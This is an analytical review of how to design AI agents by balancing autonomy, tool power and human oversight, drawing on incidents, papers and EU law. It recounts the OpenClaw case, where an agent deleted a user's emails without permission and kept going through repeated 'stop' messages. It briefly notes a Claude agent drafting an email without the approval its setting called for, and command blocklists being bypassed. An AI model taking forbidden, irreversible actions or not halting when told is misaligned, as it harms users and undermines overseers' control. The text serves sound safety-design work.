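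Two coders agreed well on classifying the incidents, with a kappa of 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types. Wang and colleagues found all 12 types at both levels of autonomy, and inferred that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes but not whether one occurs. The data can't support this inference, because a type could appear at both levels and still be ten times as common at one of them, and the databases don't record how many runs went well.

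In the observed cases, people who regained control of an agent usually did so from outside the conversation with it. In 2017, for example, an Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. The owner couldn't stop it by phone, and it stopped only after police entered the flat and unplugged it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

A case from February 2026 shows why that outside control matters. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through messaging apps. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then asked it to suggest what to delete from her real inbox, but not to act until she said so.

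The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to shorten the conversation to make room. Yue said the instruction to wait disappeared in the process. The agent then began deleting mail.

Willison (2026) reproduced the messages from Yue's phone. Yue could see the commands as they ran, including one with a comment about trashing everything in the inbox from before 15 February except what was on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting, so Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the program there.

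Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues say that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete them. If the commands just moved the emails to Gmail's trash, Yue would have had some time to restore them.

Yue could monitor the agent live and understood the problem within about a minute, but Yue's messages did not stop it. OpenClaw aborts a run when it receives certain phrases and treats everything else as an ordinary message to the agent. Version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to those phrases and allowed punctuation after them (OpenClaw, 2026), so the software probably treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation. The release notes say the new phrases were added to an existing list, so a different wording might have worked.

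An ordinary message may reach the model too late. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Command queue* documentation describes several settings. In one, a message waits until the current tool calls finish, and the model sees it before choosing its next step. In others, it waits until the run ends. The "interrupt" setting aborts the run as soon as a message arrives. The screenshot doesn't show which setting Yue's agent used.

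Even the faster of the two waiting arrangements might not have helped. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue* documentation, a new message doesn't interrupt a tool call already in progress. The agent had mentioned looping until everything old was gone. If that loop ran inside a single command, it could have deleted many emails before the model saw any message. Stopping would then still have depended on the model obeying the message.

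### A stop that works without the agent

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists about 20 English stop phrases, including all three that Yue sent. Adding phrases doesn't fix the underlying problem, because a phrase works only when it is the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" would still be treated as an ordinary message. Under the same page's instructions, users end background processes by asking the agent, so stopping those processes still depends on the agent.

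A separate control avoids the need to guess a phrase. Replit's *message queue* documentation describes a Stop button in the status bar that interrupts the agent's current work, while ordinary messages wait in a queue. For Yue's situation, a dependable interrupt would need to do more than end the model's turn:

- It must reach the harness directly, so that it works while the model is busy or has lost its instructions.
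- It must end commands that are already running, along with background processes and sub-agents.
- It must prevent new actions until a person restarts the agent. Otherwise, a scheduled task could resume the deletions.
- It must work from wherever the user is watching. Yue could see the problem on her phone but could only solve it at her computer.
- The agent must not be able to change or disable it.
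- It must report which actions finished, which it cancelled, and which it couldn't confirm.

The user should also have a second way to stop the agent, in case its computer no longer responds. Revoking the agent's Gmail access from the user's Google account would block further deletions without the user having to reach the Mac mini. This wouldn't undo requests that Gmail had already carried out, and a payment service might still process orders it had accepted.

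Stopping an agent immediately can itself cause damage. If an agent is moving records between two databases, stopping it after it deletes the originals but before it writes the copies would lose the records. A designer can prevent this by having the agent write and check the copies before it deletes the originals, so that a stop at any point leaves at least one good version. The designer can also have the agent pause at the next safe point, but only if the harness decides where that point is and the delay is short enough given the harm the stop is meant to prevent.

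Stopping an agent entirely is also a crude response when only one kind of action is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that users often could only let an agent continue or shut it down. A button that suspends only deletion would have let Yue's agent keep listing suggestions, the task she had given it.

Developers can test an agent's stop control before an emergency by giving the agent a long, harmless job, such as moving 1,000 dummy emails in a single command, and pressing stop from a phone halfway through. If emails keep moving afterwards, the control has ended the conversation without stopping the running command.

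## Whether high autonomy requires restricted agency

Summer Yue's agent could delete mail without waiting for approval. Either removing its ability to delete mail or having the harness require approval would have protected the inbox. Safin and Balta argue that designers of AI agents face this choice in general, because an agent that works with little human involvement should also have limited power to do damage.

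### The coupling argument

Their argument that autonomy and agency are coupled runs roughly as follows:

1. As autonomy increases, people have fewer chances to correct the agent's errors.
2. An uncorrected error costs more when the agent has more agency.
3. A highly autonomous agent is therefore reliable enough to use only if its agency is limited to what the model can handle alone.

The trade-off between autonomy and agency works in both directions, so a designer who accepts less autonomy can allow more agency. The conclusion that high autonomy requires restricted agency depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else makes up for the lost human correction.

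A simple calculation makes the argument more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes an error on a task, *r* the share of errors that someone corrects in time, and *L* the loss from an uncorrected error. The expected loss per task is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. If the agent's owner will accept an average loss of at most *M* per task, then

L ≤ M / (p × (1 − r))

More autonomy usually lowers *r*, and more agency usually raises *L*. A designer can still change one without the other, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as separate design choices. The formula only limits which combinations are acceptable. Similarly, a driver can choose speed and following distance separately, but a faster car needs a longer gap.

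The table uses invented error rates and an acceptable loss of €1 per task. Two of the correction rates come from Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, in which testers refused 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%.

| Who or what corrects errors | Tasks with an error | Errors corrected | Largest acceptable loss from one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive person | 2% | 90% | €500 |
| Nobody | 2% | 0% | €50 |
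| A person who does as well as the testers | 2% | 13.6% | €58 |
| A reviewer that does as well as auto mode | 2% | 89% | €455 |
| Nobody, but with a stronger model | 0.2% | 0% | €500 |

Removing the attentive person lowers the limit from €500 to €50, as the argument implies. A customer-service agent, for example, could still answer routine questions but could no longer issue €300 refunds.

### Errors that build up over many steps

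The error rate *p* applies to a whole task, so it tends to grow with the number of steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and every step is necessary, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) links this to autonomy, which "removes the person who would check a step", leaving unchecked errors to compound over a long task.

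The same formula also shows how much a better model can help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half, ln(0.5)/ln(accuracy per step). Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 69 to 693.

These figures assume that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. In practice, errors may be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 90% of tasks and only 90% of steps right on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, but it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 61%.

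Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were later. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered.

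Data on finished tasks can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. He later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual plots of success against task length don't support either claim, because some tasks are harder than others and the same plot can result from a risk that falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. In every experiment, the models did worse on those steps in the longer task, apparently mainly because the prompt contained longer lists.

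Recovery matters at least as much as the error rate. In an illustrative model by Wang, Wen and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error. While the error remains, each further step has a 5% chance of turning it into an irreversible failure. In this model, giving the agent less agency lowers the 5% chance. The table extends their calculation to an agent for which it is 0.5%.

| Chance of fixing an error, per step | Chance that an error becomes irreversible, per step | Runs with no irreversible failure after 100 steps | Runs that end with no error left |
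|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 72% | 5% |
| 25% | 5% | 64% | 58% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 95% | 85% |

Restricting agency prevents most of the irreversible failures, but without correction, only 5% of runs end free of errors. This is a problem for Safin and Balta's conclusion, because they present restricted agency as a condition for completing tasks reliably. Restricting agency makes errors less harmful, but it improves the work only if the narrower task is also easier. An autonomous agent on a long task still needs some way to find and fix its mistakes.

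*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors along the way without a person. Its designers assumed that the steps were already defined, which is rarely true of office work.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is correct if people correct errors when they have the chance. If they correct as few as Anthropic's testers did, removing them lowers the acceptable loss only from €58 to €50, so an agent with an inattentive approver needs almost the same restrictions as one with no approver. Safin and Balta's coupling is therefore strongest where human review is good. People can also correct an error after the agent has acted, as when a colleague forwards a misdirected letter, so *r* doesn't always fall to zero when no one approves the action beforehand.

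The second premise is right about tools that change things, but agency also includes what an agent can perceive, and better information can prevent errors. An email assistant that can't read the calendar will propose more meetings at times when its user is busy. Giving it access raises its agency and lowers *p*, but also creates a risk that private appointments leak. Restricting every kind of agency could therefore make the agent less reliable, so it is better to restrict mainly the tools that can cause serious harm.

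The unstated assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because an automated reviewer can make many of the corrections a person would have made. If the reviewer performs as well as auto mode did in Anthropic's study, the limit is €455, close to the limit with an attentive person. However, the commands in that study were obviously dangerous, and automated reviewers did much worse when the user hadn't said what the task allowed.

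Wang, Wen and colleagues give another reason to think review could help. They had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by older multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. A separate reviewer might have noticed it, but the study didn't test one.

Being able to undo mistakes also reduces the need for human correction, but it isn't a counterexample to Safin and Balta, because they count a reversible action as lower agency. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

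Safin and Balta acknowledge that stronger models also weaken the coupling. In the first table, lowering the error rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the limit for an unsupervised agent from €50 to €500. But it is hard to know that the rate is that low for the cases the agent will face, and people tend to give better models harder tasks. Mitchell and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on how supervision wears people down, reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They point out that different users want conflicting things, so some failures are unavoidable.

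*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* falls between these views. It recommends matching oversight, which can include AI-assisted review, to the risk and reversibility of each action. It would relax approval requirements for agents that have shown they are reliable.

The coupling argument would be easier to defend if it covered all error correction, not just correction by people. How much harm an agent should be able to do depends on how often it makes errors and how reliably people or other checks correct them. High autonomy requires restricted agency when it removes the human review that corrected most errors and nothing replaces that review.

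### The case against fully autonomous agents

Safin and Balta draw on *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, in which Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors from the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. The four examined product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports to consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They found that it increases the risks for privacy, safety and security, and increases both benefits and risks for other values, such as efficiency and relevance. They concluded that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, while systems that keep some human control offer a better balance.

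They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations, but people compared the report with other warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human control over actions that would be catastrophic and irreversible, but those people had independent evidence, which someone approving a one-line command usually lacks.

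Unusually, they define "fully autonomous" systems as those that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. In Safin and Balta's terms, this is largely a matter of agency, since a sandbox could impose those limits without involving a person. A coding agent that works unattended in a secure sandbox is therefore not fully autonomous in this sense, and neither is the unsupervised calculator agent. The case is really against agents with both high autonomy and very high agency, so it supports the coupling argument but doesn't show that autonomy alone is dangerous.

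The paper responds to two arguments for building such agents. The first is that they could help people understand human intelligence and offset human error. The second is that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and her co-authors answer that people should keep some control over any such system. This answers the second argument reasonably well, because most of the promised benefits don't obviously require giving up all control. It is less convincing where human involvement makes results worse, as Feng and colleagues say it may for extremely complex material. The review of 14 values identifies kinds of risk but doesn't measure them, so it can't show how much risk a given increase in autonomy adds.

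Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar position but allow an exception. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited. Restricting the agent's tools would meet only part of this condition, which makes it stricter than Safin and Balta's conclusion.

### Four configurations

Safin and Balta place autonomy and agency on the two axes of a chart and describe four positions.

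| Configuration | Autonomy | Agency | Example | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Baseline | Low | Low | An official pastes in a document and copies the summary into another system | Too little benefit to be worth using as an agent |
| B. Supertool | Low | High | An official triggers each step, such as updating a record or sending a formal notification | Highly viable |
| C. Autonomous monitor | High | Read-only | An agent scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard | Viable even under strict rules |
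| D. Transformative agent | High | High | An agent completes a procurement filing and writes to official records at every step | Most valuable, but hardest to deploy |

B and C are the two safe trades recommended under the coupling argument. In B, the official must choose and request each step, which probably takes more thought than approving the agent's requests. Posting a briefing in C changes the dashboard, so C is not strictly read-only, but a bad briefing is easy to delete. The larger risk is that an official relies on a briefing that omits an important law. Anthropic's usage study found few actions near D, which combines high risk with high autonomy.

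Safin and Balta also sketch "iso-viability curves", each of which connects configurations that are equally preferable for a given deployment. They draw the curves qualitatively, without assuming a formula.

"Viability" combines how useful a configuration is with whether it is acceptable, which makes the curves hard to interpret. A has low viability because it saves little work, and D because it is too risky or illegal. Safin and Balta say that a stronger model moves the curves towards the origin, where both autonomy and agency are low. That makes sense for usefulness, because a better model can achieve the same benefit with fewer tools or more supervision. A limit on acceptable risk should move the other way, because a better model makes more autonomy and agency acceptable. Designers would find it easier to draw one curve for the benefit they need and another for the risk they can accept,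 then choose a configuration between the two.

### What else changes the limits

According to Safin and Balta, five deployment parameters affect what an agent can achieve at any position on the chart:

- **Model capability.** A stronger model makes fewer errors with tools and copes better with unclear requests. A task that needs a person's approval with a weak model may be safe to automate with a strong one.
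- **Agent architecture.** An agent without lasting memory may lose track of a long case, and one that can't plan may fail to break the case into steps. Two agents with the same tools and approvals can therefore perform very differently.
- **Tool fidelity.** If a search tool returns an outdated address, a perfect model will still send the letter to the wrong place. Public offices often have to use the databases they already have, so their designers may be unable to fix this.
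- **Workflow bottlenecks.** An agent that prepares permit applications in a minute won't shorten the wait if the only official who can sign them has a backlog of three weeks.
- **Evaluation.** A designer has to decide what counts as good performance, such as accuracy or the cost of fixing errors, and build the system so that someone can measure it.

The first three mainly affect how often the agent makes errors. A bottleneck mostly limits the benefit, so giving the agent more autonomy there adds risk for little gain. Without evaluation, a designer can only guess where the limits are, although evaluation doesn't change them.

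### Sorting documents

Safin and Balta's first worked example is the mail-sorting system. The volume of mail was high, success was easy to define and a person would read each email, so the designers set out to move from A towards D.

The new email tool raised the agent's agency from level 3 (read-only) to level 4 (reversible changes). If the agent had instead written directly to an official case record, the designers would have staged its changes. Removing the expert's approval of each email raised the system's autonomy from level 4 to level 5, except for low-confidence items, which still go to an expert.

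Both autonomy and agency rose during the design, so the designers didn't have to lower one to raise the other. They relied instead on reducing errors, on the remaining errors being fairly minor, and on recipients being able to correct them. This is sensible, but Safin and Balta report neither the error rate nor the confidence threshold, so nobody else can check whether removing the approval step was justified.

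### Matching projects to funding

The second example helps individuals, small organisations and community groups find public funding among thousands of programmes. It works in two stages.

Before anyone searches, an agent reads each programme's eligibility criteria and turns them into executable rules, which it writes to a database. No person approves the individual rules. Safin and Balta rate this stage at level 5 for autonomy and level 4 for agency. The rules run in a sandbox, so they can't reach outside systems.

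In the second stage, an applicant describes a project and the system extracts a profile, including the location, the type of project and the amount of funding. A geographic tool converts postcodes and place names into standard identifiers. The applicant must check the profile before the search starts. If the system can't determine whether the project is eligible for a programme, it shows the programme, marks eligibility as uncertain and leaves the applicant to judge.

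Safin and Balta rate rule-writing as reversible, but when comparing the two examples, they describe its challenge as "managing the risk of irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions can be right if the first refers to the rule and the second to its consequences. Suppose a programme accepts organisations with up to 50 employees, but the agent writes a rule with a limit of 5. An official could correct the rule in a minute, but an organisation with 20 employees that never saw the programme may already have missed the deadline.

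None of the safeguards would catch this error. The sandbox limits what a rule can access but doesn't check whether the rule is correct. The applicant would confirm that the organisation has 20 employees, which is true. The system wouldn't report any uncertainty either, because the rule gives a clear answer. The rule could also exclude every similar applicant until someone noticed, whereas a misdirected letter usually affects one case.

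The design therefore allows the most autonomy at the stage where one error can affect the most people. It would be safer to keep each new rule as a draft until a person has compared it with the programme's text or it has given the right answers for some test profiles. This would take much less work than checking every search, because one review covers everyone who later uses the rule.

### What EU law fixes in advance

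Legal requirements can rule out a configuration no matter how low its expected loss is. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, resist over-reliance, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which is a legal form of coupling. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but for some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A high-risk agent at Feng's level 5 would probably fail Article 14, because its user can only switch it off and can't override individual decisions.

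The EU has delayed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal category depends on the field it works in, its external actions and whose rights they affect, rather than on its level of agency. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can only read CVs and return a list. A coding agent that deploys software usually isn't high-risk, though it can change far more.

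Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority to change the decision, so adding an approval button may not be enough.

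Article 22 can also cover an agent that never makes the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Removing an agent's power to reject loan applications therefore lowers its agency but may not be enough to avoid Article 22.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. Neither axis captures this restriction. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. A designer who has already graded the agent's agency will have most of that list, except for the people.

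## What the literature on these techniques does not yet cover

Safin and Balta drew up their six tactics to fill what they saw as a gap in existing work. They claim that nobody had systematically explained how to balance autonomy and agency together and, more broadly, that the literature has no systematic account of how to adjust either one. The first claim is mostly correct, but in making the second they overlook more than twenty years of research on autonomy.

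### Adjustable autonomy

An agent has adjustable autonomy if it can hand decisions to people or other agents, and take them back, as the situation changes. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for over six months. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a presentation.

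In the first approach, the agent chose once whether to decide alone or to ask the user and wait for an answer. This failed badly because one unanswered question can hold up the rest of the team. Scerri and colleagues then had the agent plan a sequence of steps. In one sequence, Friday tries to decide by itself whether its user will reach a meeting on time. If it can't decide soon enough, it postpones the meeting, and if it still can't decide, it asks the user. The agent chooses the sequence with the highest expected benefit to the team, taking into account the harm from wrong decisions, interruptions and delays. Users could also forbid particular actions or require the agent to hand over certain decisions.

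This work covers escalation more thoroughly than Safin and Balta do, with a mathematical model and months of real use, but they don't mention it in their review of earlier work. It covers agency much less, because it mostly takes the agent's tools as given.

### Pattern catalogues and guardrails

Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) started from a review of 57 studies and collected 18 patterns in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*. They describe each pattern's benefits, drawbacks and known uses, and provide a decision model for choosing among the patterns. Several patterns overlap with the techniques that set autonomy and agency. For example, "human reflection" collects people's feedback on an agent's plan, and "cross-reflection" gets feedback from another agent or model.

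Liu and colleagues relate their patterns to software qualities such as efficiency and explainability, not to autonomy and agency. They present a tool registry as a way to make tools easier to find and choose, but a designer concerned with agency would also want to know what damage each tool could do. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) argues more generally that earlier catalogues are valuable inventories but mostly lack a common theory.

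Guardrails are software checks on a model's inputs and outputs or on an agent's actions. *guardscope* (2026) describes toolkits that screen prompts, answers and actions. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), guardrails intercept each tool call and let it through, block it or return a correction, such as a note that the user ID is missing. The agent can then revise its plan and try again. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) warns that filtering actions usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools and a poorly defined scope. This warning is close to the argument that designers must choose autonomy and agency together.

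A month before Safin and Balta's paper, Zhou and colleagues also discussed sandboxes, approval gates, permissions, monitoring and feedback side by side in their review of agent infrastructure.

Most of the techniques were therefore already familiar. Safin and Balta add an axis for each tactic, the direction in which it moves an agent, and a question for deciding when to use it. For tool fencing, the question is whether a tool the agent needs can do or reach more than the task warrants. Organizing the tactics this way makes it easier to see that a designer could, for example, stage an agent's writes instead of adding an approval step.

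The paper calls its list of techniques illustrative, but two omissions matter to its framework. The list omits monitoring, although the framework's highest level of autonomy assumes that a person monitors the agent and can intervene. It also omits feedback, although the designers of the paper's mail-sorting system removed a checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate. Limits on an agent's steps, running time or spending are missing too.

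### The evidence for each technique

The table shows what kinds of evidence exist for each technique. A replication means another group repeated the same measurement. A combination test means researchers changed one technique while another was in place, or switched several on and off together. A "no" doesn't rule out unpublished work, since companies test their products privately.

| Technique | Definition | Working implementation | Controlled experiment | Field data | Independent replication | Test in combination |
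|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval rates, but not missed dangers | No | Partly: Magentic-UI's protections, switched off together |
| Automated review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly from vendors | No; outside tests used other tasks | Partly: with clearer user instructions |
| Delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes, for accuracy | Users' reports of failures | No | Partly: with checks between agents |
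| Tool restrictions and sandboxes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against test attacks | Incidents and one vendor's figures | No | Only with simulated approval |
| Standing rules | Yes | Yes | Yes: Yan | No | No | No |
| Write staging | Yes | Yes | Yes, with artificial faults | Pull requests | No | No |
| Escalation | Yes | Yes | Yes, with simulated people | Electric Elves, Utah's referrals | No | Partly: with postponed meetings |
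| Feedback that changes permissions | Loose | Yes | No | Utah's pilots | No | No |
| Monitoring and interruption | Yes | Yes | Only for older automation | Usage data, interviews, incidents | Only for older automation | No |

Every technique has an entry in the column for working implementations, but an implementation shows only that someone can build the technique. Similarly, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, accept a company's product record as evidence of a feature's existence and design, but not as independent evidence that it works. They found that the evidence that agents can take more kinds of action is stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify those actions or recover from mistakes.

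Replications are scarce partly because the products change quickly. For example, Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default mode since its February usage study, so a repeat would measure a different system. Outsiders also lack the session logs and often can't inspect the software.

Few studies test combinations of these techniques because there are so many possibilities. The nine techniques in the table form 36 pairs, and switching each on or off gives 512 configurations. Earned autonomy is hard to test for a different reason, because an experiment must run long enough for an agent to build up a track record.

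Standing rules lack field data because such data is hard to collect. The companies that store users' rules could count how often each rule blocks something, but they would also have to find out whether each block was correct.

### What recent reviews conclude

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities:

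- little effort for the user, which 12 systems aimed for
- rules with a formal definition, which 11 had
- enforcement that gives the same result every time, which 12 had

No system combined low effort, predictable enforcement and formal rules. Five combined low effort with predictable enforcement, and two combined low effort with formal rules. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. This matters in long sessions, where a user may want to withdraw access as soon as the agent no longer needs it.

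Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either asked for approval often or let a model decide with little explanation. In Claude's chatbot, the "Needs approval" setting didn't always trigger a request, and Claude once created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode didn't let users set permissions for its remote browser. The researchers couldn't see the products' internal rules, and the products may have changed since. Still, the Claude example shows that a setting's name doesn't reliably indicate how much autonomy an agent has.

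*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares what companies deploy with what researchers study. Approval prompts appear in 15 of the 21 products surveyed but only 5 of the 59 papers, and limits on scope appear in 16 products but only 4 papers. Eight papers propose labelling data as trusted or untrusted, which none of the products let users do. The survey's coverage ends in April 2026, and studies by Yan and by Salerno and colleagues have since added evidence on how people handle approval. Its statement that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge safety is also out of date, because automated reviewers now approve many actions.

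*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability in applications built on language models. It concludes that most independent tests of human oversight use simulated conditions, and that researchers rarely measure how often people override a system in actual use. It also finds that legal duties are most specific for human oversight and monitoring after release, where the evidence is weakest.

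That conclusion needs some care when applied to agents. The framework behind it assumes that a person reads each output before anyone acts on it, and leaves agents to future work. The literature search also ended in March 2026, before Anthropic published its comparison of real sessions and before Utah's acne pilot began. But much of the newer evidence also comes from simulations, including Yan's experiment and Anthropic's study of testers.

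In June 2026, Dhanorkar and colleagues judged that most research on human oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Their own interviews, and the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, are part of a growing body of work on what people do in practice. These studies describe habits well but can't show which habits prevent harm. There are still few experiments in which researchers change one control in ordinary work and measure the effect on mistakes.

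### The effects of combined techniques

Designers almost always use several techniques together. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes layered protection as standard industrial practice, but notes that the layers rarely form a single formal structure and that the evidence for them is mainly empirical.

Adding up the benefits of separate layers can overstate their combined protection. In Anthropic's controlled study, the human testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. People might also read less carefully if they know that a model has already approved an action.

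Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found a similar gap in research on technical controls. Researchers in the 39 papers surveyed almost never compared sandboxes with access rules on a shared benchmark. One of the studies tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands and found that 69% to 99% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. No paper on sandboxes tested how well its sandbox held up after such a list had failed.

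A useful experiment would randomly assign people to four versions of the same agent, with or without an automated reviewer and with or without staged writes. Everyone would approve the agent's changes, some of which would contain planted errors. The researchers would measure how many errors took lasting effect, how much work people finished and how long it took. They would need about 280 participants to measure the interaction between the two techniques as precisely as they could measure a simple difference between two groups of 35 people.

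### A common measure of autonomy and agency

Without a way to measure how much a technique changes an agent's autonomy or agency, designers can't easily judge whether a tighter sandbox makes up for a removed approval step. Safin and Balta leave measuring their curves to future work, and existing scales often give the same agent conflicting ratings.

One candidate measure of autonomy is the share of consequential actions that take effect without a person's decision. The actions would need weights, so that one large payment doesn't count the same as one edited file. To measure agency, testers could take the model's place in a copy of the real environment and see how much damage they could do with the model's tools and credentials. Because people would choose the actions, the result wouldn't depend on how careful a particular model is.

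Researchers could apply both measures to about 50 versions of several agents, with known differences in their tools and approval rules. Separate teams would score each version without seeing one another's results. The measures would be useful if the teams agreed and the scores predicted losses in later tests. A large disagreement would show which settings need a clearer description.

### Work outside software engineering

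Much of the evidence comes from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check and reverse because they can run tests and restore an earlier version of the code. An official deciding on a housing benefit can't run such tests, and an applicant may lose their home before anyone corrects a mistake. Designers therefore can't assume that reviewing finished work, which suits many coding tasks, is enough in a benefits office.

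There are some exceptions. Yan studied people without software backgrounds, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about hypothetical requests for their data, then used the answers to build a preliminary model that predicts their decisions. Such a model could reduce the number of prompts, but the requests it predicts people would approve may not be safe. Utah's pilots provide real cases from medicine. Safin and Balta give two examples from public services but report no measurements.

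A public office could run a field experiment that randomly assigns incoming letters to two groups. In one, an expert would confirm the department before the agent forwards the letter. In the other, the agent would forward the letter directly and someone would check it later. Auditors who didn't know the assignment would examine a random sample from each group and record wrong deliveries, the time needed to correct them and any harm to the sender. The office should begin with letters that are easy to redirect, and exclude confidential ones until the error rate is known.

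### Chains of several agents

When one agent hands work to another, a mistake or a forgotten restriction can spread. In a hypothetical system where each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving a restriction, the chance that it lasts through five handoffs is only 77%. A designer who tests only single handoffs could easily miss this problem.

Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one addressed malicious users in settings with several users or agents. Zhu and Cai write that shared protocols help agents exchange tasks but don't make the delegation trustworthy.

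Researchers could give chains of one, two, four and eight agents the same tasks, each with a restriction such as "don't contact the supplier". Half the chains would pass the restriction along only in words, while the other half would also carry a permission record that software enforces. Researchers would mainly measure how often any agent broke the restriction. Some runs should include a person who doesn't answer a question, because Electric Elves showed that one missing reply can disrupt a whole team.

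### Tests by people other than vendors

Anthropic and OpenAI produced much of the evidence about their own approval systems. They have the best data, but they also have a commercial interest in the results and choose which figures to publish. Unpublished figures, such as how many sessions a company's safety systems flagged in each mode, can matter most to a buyer.

Outside researchers have tested some of these systems, and METR's three-week examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows that companies can give outsiders deep access. But these separate studies don't provide a fair comparison between products.

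An independent laboratory could solve this by giving every reviewer the same recorded actions, user instructions and tool results. It would keep the cases secret, publish its scoring rules in advance and repeat the test after each major update. It would report false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

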